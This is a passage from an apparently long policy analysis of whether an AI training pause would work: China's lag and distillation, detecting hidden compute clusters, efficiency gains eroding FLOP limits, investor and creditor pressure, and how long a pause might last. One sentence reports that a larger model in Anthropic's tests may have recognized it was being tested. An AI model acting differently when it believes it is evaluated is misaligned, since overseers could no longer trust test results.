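For a pause, the lag in months matters more than the gap in points because it determines how soon outsiders would catch up with the paused frontier. In *Red Lines* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put China 3 to 12 months behind. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the lag at up to nine months. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American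 pause. A wider gap in scores does not necessarily mean a longer lag. The top American score rose seven points in little more than a month, and at that exceptional pace 18 points would take about three months.

These comparisons leave out models that American companies have finished but not released. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's own capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Chinese developers are therefore further behind the real frontier than they appear in the public rankings. The public frontier could also keep rising for months after a halt to training, if companies could still release models they had already trained.

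The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind the frontier. A pause could not recall the copies already in circulation, and people could keep adapting them. These models are already capable enough to matter. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which one of them, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

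### Would an American pause slow China too?

Chinese developers learn partly from American models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee wants penalties for distillation, so it has a reason to stress its importance. But if the finding is even partly right, it supports Lifland and colleagues' argument that an American pause would slow China as well.

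The argument is stronger for a long pause than for a short one. A developer nine months behind can keep copying existing American models until it catches up. After that, it has no better ones to copy.

Others expect China to catch up regardless. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American developers against a changing group of dozens in China, each strong enough to affect the economics of AI. With so many developers, one company's bad year is less likely to stall the country. But having more developers does not give China more chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. 虎嗅 cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has more than 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers. Copying a model takes far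 less computing power than surpassing it, so the shortage would hurt China most after it had caught up.

The amount of progress during an American pause depends on how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress. Suppose Chinese developers are nine months behind and normally advance as fast as American ones. If distillation contributes nothing, they would reach the paused American frontier after nine months, then advance it at the usual speed. A one-year pause would therefore allow three months' worth of new frontier progress, and a two-year pause would allow 15 months' worth.

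If distillation instead supplies 40% of Chinese progress and the benefit disappears as soon as the pause begins, catching up takes 15 months (9 ÷ 0.6). A one-year pause would end before China passed the frontier. A two-year pause would leave China nine months to advance it at 60% of the normal pace, which amounts to about five months' worth of new progress. The actual result would probably fall between these cases, because the benefit would fade gradually. The 40% is illustrative, but the calculation suggests that China would advance the frontier by between zero and a quarter of the normal amount during a one-year American pause, and by about a fifth to three-fifths during a two-year one.

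If China joined, the remaining outsiders would be much further from the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to reach it. Countries other than the United States and China have received only about 18% of recent computing power, and many of them would be under pressure from both.

### How large a secret project could be

Chip records are the broadest source of evidence on who might be cheating. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips, or 5%, unaccounted for.

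That million is a rough and very generous upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, because a single project would have to control every missing chip to reach it. A cluster that size would also need about 1,300 megawatts (MW) of electricity, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. This figure scales up an estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 MW.

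Satellite images are most useful for sites above about 10 MW, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. One automated classifier cited by Koopmanschap and Barten identified every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records can narrow the search. Published estimates put the number of data centers above 10 MW worldwide between 335 and 1,325. This is probably an undercount, but still few enough to examine individually.

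Inspectors can then visit the suspicious sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding documents from companies that supply data center equipment, cameras inside declared sites and checks of building plans. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblowers and records of who holds each chip valuable even for detecting work spread over many small clusters. Scher and Thiergart include spies, accidental leaks and interviews, and rate gathering intelligence from people in this way as highly feasible within a year.

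The table shows why size matters. The last column covers one training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming the chips run at half their peak speed. It excludes the experiments that come before the run.

| H100s or equivalent | Approximate power | Chance of finding the site | Time for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | High; hard to conceal | About 3 weeks |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Fairly high, but uncertain if the owner conceals it | About 8 months |
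| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much lower | About 6 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could entirely rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They caution that the 10,000-chip figure is based on a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Several moderately good detection methods can be strong together. If chip records, power records, satellites and informants each had an independent 40% chance of exposing a secret project, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 87% (1 − 0.6⁴). The real figure would be lower, because a government that deceived inspectors would probably also try to hide the project from satellites.

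### How soon would anyone notice?

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate which sites investigators could find, but not how long it would take to find them. Past weapons programs suggest it could take anywhere from a couple of years to more than a decade. Iran started building its Natanz enrichment plant around 2000, and an exile group exposed it in August 2002. Western leaders revealed a second Iranian site, Fordow, in September 2009, about three years after work began there. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons program for about 15 years before a defector revealed its scale in 1989.

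A two-year pause might therefore end before anyone discovered a violation. But even if a secret project's final training run took only three weeks, the project would first need time to gather chips, build or convert a site and run experiments. If investigators had a 40% chance of finding it in any given year, they would have a 64% chance of finding it within two years (1 − 0.6²).

A hidden project with 100,000 H100s would be small compared with the companies that had paused. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has computing power equal to 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, which are considerably faster than H100s, so the project would have less than 6% of OpenAI's computing power. It could match the best models from before the pause if it had stolen a model or knew the leading methods, but it would struggle to move far beyond them in a year or two.

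The supply of new chips is easier to control than the existing stock. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips, only three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored building. A secret project would then have to rely largely on chips hidden before the pause began, which would gradually become outdated.

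### Better methods under a fixed limit

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. It improves when researchers find better model designs, cleaner data or more effective ways to train, and a limit on FLOP does not stop this. If efficiency doubles, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP achieves what used to take 2 × 10²⁵.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, twice the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues used for their draft agreement. The estimate comes from putting many tests on a common scale to compare models that were never run on the same tests.

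Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He also thinks that as research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single run, as 机器之心 reports. If so, a company could keep competing at the frontier under a ban on larger runs.

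Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the Hugging Face incident fell outside regulation because the rules relied on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He argued that rules should also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Anthropic expects its proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to affect its own models more than most competitors', because it believes it trains more efficiently.

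The disclosure covers most but not all Claude models. On the LessWrong page *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir_Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5. If that guess is right, a ban at 10²⁶ would have stopped Fable 5 when Anthropic trained it. But a threefold improvement in methods would bring an equally capable model within the limit, and that takes a little over seven months if methods improve sixfold a year.

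### How much progress a fixed limit would leave

Training compute and efficiency multiply each other. If compute grows fourfold in a year and efficiency sixfold, the newest models are trained with the equivalent of 24 times as much compute as those of a year before (4 × 6). Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, which gives each factor's share of the growth. Efficiency contributes ln 6 ÷ ln 24 = 1.79 ÷ 3.18, or about 56%. Freezing the size of training runs would remove the other 44%, which comes from compute.

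At the low end of Epoch AI's long-run estimate, the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year. In the group's latest figure, for the supply of chips, Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The largest runs can outgrow that supply for a while if a company devotes a rising share of its chips to one run, but not forever, so 2.5-fold may be a better guide to the next few years.

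A pause might also slow the search for better methods, because researchers need computing power for experiments. The last column of the table shows the case where a pause halves the rate of efficiency gains on a log scale, from sixfold a year to about 2.4-fold (√6).

| Normal yearly growth in training compute | Progress that continues if only compute stops growing | Progress that continues if efficiency gains also halve |
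|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 66% | 33% |
| 4-fold | 56% | 28% |
| 5-fold | 53% | 26% |

With fourfold growth, a two-year pause would allow about 13 and a half months' worth of normal progress if efficiency kept improving at full speed, and about seven months' worth, or 28%, if the gains halved. The blogger Peter McCluskey assumes that a pause would slow progress fivefold, which implies a somewhat lower figure of 20%. The result is also sensitive to the efficiency estimate. With threefold gains instead of sixfold, 44% of progress would continue if efficiency kept improving at full speed, and 22% if the gains halved.

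These percentages assume that the limit constrains developers immediately. If the limit were above the size of their current runs, they could continue much as before until they reached it.

### Would a pause really slow the search for better methods?

A halt to large training runs would not slow that search by itself, and could speed it up by freeing chips for experiments. Halving the gains would probably take a separate limit on research computing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company that cuts the share of its computing devoted to improving capabilities from 66% to 20%, about three-tenths of the original amount. If the speed of research rose with the square root of computing, that cut would slow research to about 55% of its former speed (√0.3). The square root is an assumption, and a stronger dependence on computing would mean a larger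 slowdown.

AI could make up for some of the experiments lost during a pause. Existing models would still be available during most kinds of pause, and companies already rely on them heavily. The share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads has risen from under 1% to 26%, according to 虎嗅. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speed-up from AI in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times in early 2026, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. With fewer chips, researchers could use these models to plan experiments more carefully and waste fewer of them.

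Outsiders cannot easily check how far this has gone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusually close access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways anyway.

However, some improvements help mainly at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a training run 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Researchers limited to small runs might overlook it, and would gain little from it even if they found it. Past efficiency gains also came while training runs were growing, so efficiency would probably improve less than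 sixfold a year if the size of runs were capped. Davidson nevertheless thinks the effect is small, given how companies probably measure their progress.

A pause that covered only pretraining would let much more progress continue than the table suggests. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index, partly because of reinforcement learning, according to 机器之心. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes the same pattern in three Claude models, which had almost identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140. The scores come from tests with differing settings, so small differences mean little, but the 22-point rise from GPT-4o to o3 is harder to dismiss.

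### Ways to reduce the leakage, and what they cost

Governments could lower the threshold as methods improve. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, holding capability steady would require cutting a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year, 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two and 4.6 × 10²³ after three. The last figure is about half the compute Meta used to train its largest Llama 2 model in 2023. By then, a rule meant for a handful of companies would also apply to universities and start-ups.

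The strict limits that Koopmanschap and Barten compare range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, better methods would make up for this thousandfold difference in less than four years. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposed treaty whose members would review the limit at least once a year. Annual reviews may be too slow, since efficiency could grow sixfold between them.

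A falling threshold also makes secret work harder to find. Suppose a dangerous project needs 100,000 H100s today. If the computation needed falls sixfold a year, the project would need only 10,000 after about 15 months, few enough for satellites to start missing it. If the computation falls threefold a year, this would take about 25 months. Chip performance per watt is also rising about 1.6-fold a year, according to Scher and Thiergart, so the power needed would fall even faster than the computation.

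Caps on research computing target the rate at which methods improve, which is the source of the problem. Their main drawback is that they require intrusive auditing. In the system proposed by Dean and Larsen, companies would record how much computing each task used, and who ran it, in a database that auditors could check. They concede that a basic version would not withstand companies determined to cheat, but think further measures could keep the error to about 6%. A cap would also slow useful research unrelated to frontier models, unless regulators could reliably distinguish it from frontier research. And it would not affect ideas that need few chips to test.

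Legal limits on research could also cover those ideas. Scher and colleagues support such limits reluctantly, calling restrictions on research "normally a bad idea". They argue that without them, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous models. They think it is unclear whether governments could monitor those computers, and that doing so would be wrong anyway. They also worry about sudden advances. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own, which a regulator lowering the threshold on a fixed schedule could not have anticipated.

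Research limits have the most serious drawbacks of the three. Governments would have to track what scientists work on, and could abuse that power. A mistaken ban might also block the safety research that a pause is supposed to make time for.

| Remedy | What would still leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Falling threshold | Improvements made between reviews | Controls on many smaller developers; weaker detection |
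| Cap on research computing | Ideas that need few experiments | Close auditing; slower research in other fields |
| Limits on research | Secret or foreign research | Monitoring of scientists; lost discoveries |

Pachocki suggests limiting how well a pretrained model may predict text. Unlike a FLOP threshold, this would also restrict gains from better pretraining methods. Larsen and colleagues object that companies could game the limit, for instance by building an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z and so scored badly. Kaplan fears that it would push developers towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic's tests provide tentative evidence that this could be less safe. Among four models that went through later training together, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less, with misbehavior scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67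 for the largest. But the largest may also have been the best at recognizing that it was being tested.

Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, developers would publish their advances in methods. The commenter backslashN points out that this is safe only if governments monitor every cluster large enough to use the advances, which looks less likely if frontier models need under 10²⁶ FLOP. Another commenter concluded that secret projects are easier than the plan assumed and that a pause could not last as long.

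Continued progress matters more the longer a pause lasts. Governments could offset it during a short pause by setting the limit lower at the start, without changing it later. If progress is sixfold a year, a six-month pause would need a limit about 2.4 times lower, a two-year pause one 36 times lower, and a three-year pause one 216 times lower. The limits needed for the longer pauses would stop a great deal of harmless work from the first day, so a cap on research computing is more practical for a pause of several years.

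## Would idle data centers and sunk investment prevent or shorten a pause?

Financial pressure could prevent a long pause, but little of it would come from idle data centers, because companies could use most of the freed chips to serve customers. Investors would lose far more from slower growth in AI revenue than they had expected. The pressure would be strongest before a pause and in its first weeks, and would build again after about a year as large computing bills came due.

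### The sums at stake

Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on data centers, chips and other capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in the full year. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027, "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market". Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives a higher figure for 2026, $777 billion, perhaps because it counts more companies. It shows forecasts of $1.1–1.2 trillion for each year from 2027 to 2030.

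The large cloud companies used to pay for construction with their own cash. By December 2025 they were increasingly borrowing for it, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025). The cash left over after capital spending has since shrunk. For the four companies Fitzgerald follows, it was $62 billion over the latest 12 months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Spending another $270 billion or so in 2027 would require much higher profits or a lot more debt.

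Anthropic has committed to spend an unusually large amount for its size. In early November it disclosed $895.4 billion of future commitments, mostly for computing, and it raised the total to $900.9 billion in a later filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $71 billion is due by the end of September 2027, another $381 billion by the end of 2030, and the remaining $449 billion mostly by 2045. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion.

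Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that about $214 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate. That total excludes an estimated $150–175 billion in further computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). In September, Parekh put OpenAI's computing commitments at about $750 billion.

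### Which of this money should affect the decision?

Money already spent on data centers should not prevent or shorten a pause. If a company has put $50 billion into a data center, neither pausing nor training will bring that money back. A rational owner compares only what the site could earn and cost from now on, with and without a pause. But people do not always reason this way. Britain and France kept funding the Concorde airliner long after its commercial prospects had faded, partly because they had already spent so much.

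Stopping saves money on future payments that a company can cancel, which counts in favor of a pause. Payments it owes either way don't favor pausing or continuing, but the company still needs enough revenue to make them. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that some of Anthropic's agreements may require payment even for capacity it does not use, while its customers can leave at any time. If a pause cut revenue far enough, the company could default.

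Expected revenue matters most, because a pause changes it directly. Loan terms also matter, because a lender may be able to demand early repayment if a borrower's revenue or the value of its chips falls below an agreed level, which can turn a gradual loss into a sudden one. Suppliers could lose money too. Broadcom, a chip company, is backstopping a $63 billion chip deal (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*) and could bear losses if the deal went wrong.

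### How much computing would a pause free?

Anthropic uses more of its computing for research than for serving customers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 the company spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion, or about 40% of the total, on serving customers. That share fell to less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

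Epoch AI found that final training runs, which produce the finished models, took only a small share of research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. A pause would therefore leave many chips idle only if it restricted other research as well as large training runs.

Even if the leading developers stopped all research and training, most of the world's AI chips would be unaffected. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If each devoted 60% of its computing power to research and training, halting that work would free less than 30% of the world's supply.

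Customers would probably want much of the computing that a pause freed. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending was not buying enough computing to meet demand, and in June Bogaart and colleagues reported that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. *State of AI 2026* (2026), by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, reports that the service handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in a week in late November 2026. That 46-fold rise exaggerates the growth in demand, because it covers one fast-growing platform and AI agents reread their own work many times.

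If the freed chips were 30% of the world's supply, they would add 43% to the capacity available for everything else (30 ÷ 70). If demand at current prices doubled every year, it would absorb the added capacity in about six months. In practice it would take longer, because data centers already under construction would keep opening.

Training and serving use similar chips, so switching chips from one to the other is partly a matter of software and networking. Changing the contracts could take longer. Analysts quoted by 许 in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* say that Musk rents computing power from xAI's Colossus data center to Anthropic but can take it back with 90 days' notice, while Google has leased out its own chips for long periods without such a clause. Capacity can therefore change hands within months, but some contracts could delay this.

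Safety research could take up some of the rest. It used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That is about 4% of all the company's computing if research uses 60%. Raising that share to the 25% minimum that Lifland and colleagues propose would absorb another 21 percentage points. This would keep chips in use but bring in no revenue.

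### A one-gigawatt example

Suppose a data center that draws one gigawatt of power costs $50 billion to build and equip. Fitzgerald reports that Google puts about 65% of its technical spending into servers and networking, which it expects to last six years, and 35% into data centers. Applying that split, and assuming a 20-year life for the buildings, the yearly costs would be:

- **Servers and networking:** $5.4 billion ($32.5 billion over six years)
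- **Buildings and power equipment:** $0.9 billion ($17.5 billion over 20 years)
- **Interest:** $3 billion, at 6%
- **Electricity:** $0.5 billion, at $60 per megawatt-hour

The total cost is about $10 billion a year. If research and training use 60% of the site, a strict pause that stops 90% of that work frees 54% of the chips, which cost $5.4 billion a year. The table also shows a narrower pause that stops only the largest training runs, assuming those runs use 10% of the site. "Reuse" is the share of the freed chips that the company uses for paying work.

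| Type of pause | Yearly cost of freed chips | Loss at 80% reuse | Loss at 30% reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs only | $1.0 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 90% of research and training | $5.4 billion | $1.1 billion | $3.8 billion |

Falling prices are a larger danger than idle chips. With 80% reuse, the strict pause would leave 89% of the site in use. If the freed chips pushed the price of computing down by 25%, the site would earn only 67% of what it had before (0.89 × 0.75). If it had been breaking even, it would lose $3.3 billion a year, three times as much as from idle chips alone.

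Who bears that loss depends on the contract. If an AI company had rented the whole site under a lease it could not cancel, it would still owe the full rent, and the owner would lose money only if the company failed to pay. If the AI company owned the site, it would have to keep paying $3.5 billion a year for interest and electricity. The other $6.3 billion is a yearly share of money it had already spent.

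### McCluskey's estimate of the losses

*Financial Costs of an AI Pause*, a post on Peter McCluskey's blog (Bayesian Investor, May 31, 2026), is the most detailed public estimate of what a pause would cost investors. In his scenario, job losses and alarming accidents persuade governments to act in late 2027, and an international agency enforces strict limits for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90%, cheaper computing encourages more use of existing models, and AI capabilities improve at a fifth of the usual speed.

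In his median case, the S&P 500 index of large American companies immediately falls 27.8%, a loss of about $20 trillion. The index recovers part of the loss within a year.

| Sector | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI laboratories | 69% | 64% |
| Chipmakers | 56% | 50% |
| Companies that build on AI models | 44% | 34% |
| Large cloud companies | 34% | 24% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | 12% | 1% |
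| Total | 28% | 18% |

Hardly any of this comes from idle equipment. In the model, AI revenue in the first year of the pause is $911 billion, only 2% less than the year before. But investors had expected it to grow 63%, to $1.52 trillion, and share prices depend on expected growth.

The next table shows how the immediate fall in the S&P 500 changes when McCluskey varies one assumption at a time.

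| Assumption | Smallest fall | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| How central AI is to economic growth | 22.5% | 31.8% |
| How much AI's value depends on new frontier training | 22.2% | 31.2% |
| How fast the supply of computing would grow | 24.1% | 30.8% |
| How strict the rules are after the pause | 24.5% | 30.3% |
| Length of the pause (one to four years) | 27.5% | 29.6% |
| How many easy gains from AI remain | 27.1% | 28.4% |

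The length of the pause has little effect on lost revenue because, in the model, restrictions continue after it ends. Once training resumes, AI improves at half the speed it would have without rules, and the revenue gap widens every year until 2040. The two years of the pause account for about 0.3% of the revenue lost by then, before discounting. The model therefore mostly estimates the cost of permanent regulation. A pause would cost investors much less if they expected a full return to normal afterwards.

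The result also depends on what investors believe beforehand. McCluskey assumes that without a pause, markets would expect economic growth to climb gradually to 30% a year by 2040. If they expected only modest growth, AI shares would fall less. Some of the outputs are also inconsistent with each other. The implied loss for the AI sector is $840 trillion, 42 times the fall in share prices in the same results. The ranking of the assumptions is more useful than the precise figure of 27.8%.

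One reader objected that the analysis confused the stock market with the economy, because money that leaves AI shares moves into the next most promising companies, and workers and equipment eventually follow. The model includes some of this shift, since the rest of the S&P 500 recovers almost fully within a year. Another reader argued that AI companies could justify their valuations only by replacing human labor on a huge scale, which would anger the public enough to change the politics. A third doubted that two years would be long enough to solve alignment. McCluskey replied that he expected both the pause and its end to be messy compromises.

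McCluskey has interests on both sides. He owns AI-related shares and was selling some of them because of the risk of a pause, but he has also given money to groups preparing for one and has bet on one in prediction markets.

### How losses become political pressure

Most American adults own shares, often through retirement accounts. In McCluskey's median case, someone with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund would have $72,200 left just after the announcement and $82,400 a year later. The loss would hurt people close to retirement most, and they vote in large numbers.

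Two recent episodes suggest how governments might respond. In April 2025, after President Trump announced broad tariffs, the S&P 500 fell about 12% in four trading days, and bond prices fell too. A day later he suspended most of the new tariffs for 90 days. But in March 2020, governments closed much of the economy to slow COVID-19 while the S&P 500 was falling by a third. Leaders will accept large financial losses when voters can see the danger, so a pause that followed a deadly AI disaster would be much easier to defend than one based on test results.

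Each lender has more at stake than each saver. A bank or insurer that has financed data centers depends on the rent from them, and can tell officials that defaults would spread to other borrowers. Officials who feared a financial crisis might offer emergency loans, which would let the pause continue, or they might lift the pause.

States with many data centers would lose construction work first, because companies would cancel or postpone new sites. Owners would still owe property tax on finished sites. Local officials and building unions would therefore object to a pause more where construction was booming than where it had finished.

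Newly public companies are a newer source of pressure. Anthropic planned to start trading on Nasdaq on November 19. Traders on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* gave about a two-in-three chance that it would be worth $1.5–1.75 trillion. At a valuation of $1.6 trillion, the 69% fall in McCluskey's model would erase about $1.1 trillion.

Shareholders would have few ways to make Anthropic resist a pause. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters, an independent trust can elect a majority of the board, and the company must balance profit against the public benefit. A low share price would still make it harder for the company to raise money and to keep employees it pays partly in shares.

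The filing also shows how much Anthropic's plans depend on continued progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets it to mean that the business plan centers on AI that improves itself, and that pacing measures other than outside evaluators have to cover the whole industry. A month later, Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks on its own. It will therefore make some sacrifices without the rest of the industry, but a year-long stop would be a far larger sacrifice.

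### Who would gain, or would not mind?

AI developers might lose less than their investors fear if their rivals also stopped training frontier models. Much of their research spending goes toward keeping up with one another. According to Sacra, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and spent about $5 billion on expensive short-term computing. If a fifth of that computing was for research and Anthropic had not needed to buy it, the company would have made an operating profit. Customers would also have less reason to leave during a coordinated pause, because no competitor could offer a much better model. If only one company stopped, it would have the same bills and would probably lose customers.

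Businesses that use AI would pay less for computing, at least for a while. Borrowers might gain too. In McCluskey's model, interest rates in 2029 are about 11% without AI regulation but about 7% with a pause, because AI companies compete less for money. Workers who fear losing their jobs, and residents who blame data centers for their electricity bills, might welcome a pause even if it lowered share prices. Developers just behind the frontier would get time to catch up.

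These groups are large, but most of their members would gain little or not notice the gain. A company that stands to lose hundreds of billions of dollars has more reason to hire lobbyists than a homeowner has to campaign for a slightly cheaper mortgage. McCluskey expects the financial losses to create "medium-sized political pressures to weaken the pause", and job losses to create significant pressure in the other direction.

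### Before a pause or during it?

Financial pressure probably has its effect mainly before a pause, while companies can still persuade legislators to reject or weaken it. They still have all their investment to protect, and nobody can yet prove how large the losses would be. The investment research firm 22V Research (2026) already listed government action to regulate or stop AI development among the issues to watch before Anthropic's share sale.

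Share prices would fall less when a pause was announced if investors already thought one was possible. For example, if a pause would lower prices by 27.8% and investors gave it a 40% chance, prices would already be about 11% lower, and the announcement would lower them by a further 19%. A pause that followed a long public debate in Congress would therefore cause a smaller sudden fall than a surprise order from the president.

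If a pause survived its first few weeks, pressure from financial markets would probably ease, because the losses would be in the past and some shares would be recovering. But any hint of an early end would still raise AI share prices, so a president would always have a quick way to please investors.

Pressure from creditors would grow later in a pause. If a pause began now and held Anthropic's revenue at $68 billion a year, that revenue would nearly cover the $71 billion of commitments due by September 2027, before salaries and other costs. Over the next 39 months, the commitments average about $117 billion a year, $49 billion more than that revenue. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, and the share sale would add to it. The company could probably get through one year of flat revenue, but a second or third would force it to renegotiate, borrow heavily or seek government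 help.

Revenue might well keep growing during a pause, as companies used the chips freed from training to serve more customers, and this would postpone that moment. Amodei has said that Anthropic plans its commitments around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. But that scenario still includes growth, and a company would face much more pressure if its revenue stopped growing.

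## How long would a pause last?

A pause by American developers alone would probably last less than a year, because Chinese developers would be catching up. A pause that also bound China could last for years, if the two governments had a way of ending it that both trusted. Several past moratoria outlasted their announced terms, but most required far smaller sacrifices than an AI pause would.

### Announced length, actual length and delay

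A pause's announced length, its actual length and how long its effects last can all differ. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government announced a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. Officials lifted it after about four and a half months, but did not issue the first new deepwater permit until nine months after the halt began.

The effect of an AI pause is more likely to be shorter than the pause itself, as with Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay. But the effect could outlast the pause, as it did with drilling, if developers needed a license to resume and the licensing office was slow.

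### Reading a duration forecast as a survival curve

A survival curve gives the probability that something lasts at least a given time. Actuaries use such curves for human lifespans. The curve never rises as the time gets longer. The median is the time at which it crosses 50%, and the mean is the area under it.

Dividing a later point on the curve by an earlier one gives the chance that a pause that has reached the earlier point will reach the later one. If 40% of pauses last at least six months and 20% last at least a year, a pause that has reached six months has a 50% chance of reaching a year.

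The same method gives a rough curve for the Swift Centre panel's forecast of the delay to TED-AI. The inputs are the panel's 19% chance of a delay of a year or more and Oscar's median of about four months and mean of about eight. Only the 12-month probability in the table is the panel's own answer. The others are estimates that fit the median and mean.

| Delay of at least | Probability | Chance of reaching it from the row above |
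|---|---|---|
| 1 month | About 88% | – |
| 6 months | About 42% | About 48% |
| 12 months | 19% | About 45% |
| 24 months | About 7% | About 36% |

The figures for one and six months come from straight lines between 100% at zero, 50% at four months and 19% at 12 months. The area under those lines is 5.76 months, which is how much the first year contributes to the mean delay of eight months. Time after the first year must contribute the other 2.24 months. Only 19% of delays last that long, so those must run for nearly 12 more months on average (2.24 ÷ 0.19 = 11.8). If the chance of a delay ending is constant from then on, about 36% of delays that reach one year also reach two (e^(−12/11.8)).

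That last figure is very sensitive to rounding. A mean of 7.5 months would lower it to 27%, and a mean of 8.5 would raise it to 44%.

The forecasters' own answers ranged much more widely, from 17% to 80%. If the lowest answer is right, a delay that has lasted a year has about a 14% chance of ending in each further month and would typically last about five more months. If the highest is right, the monthly chance is about 2% and the delay would typically last about three more years.

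Both answers can be reasonable, depending on how likely a US–China deal seems. Suppose two forecasters agree that a year-long delay has a 90% chance of reaching two years if such a deal backs it, and a 10% chance otherwise. A forecaster who expects a deal to be behind 9% of year-long delays would answer 17% (0.09 × 0.9 + 0.91 × 0.1), while one who expects a deal to be behind 87.5% of them would answer 80%.

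### How long past moratoria lasted

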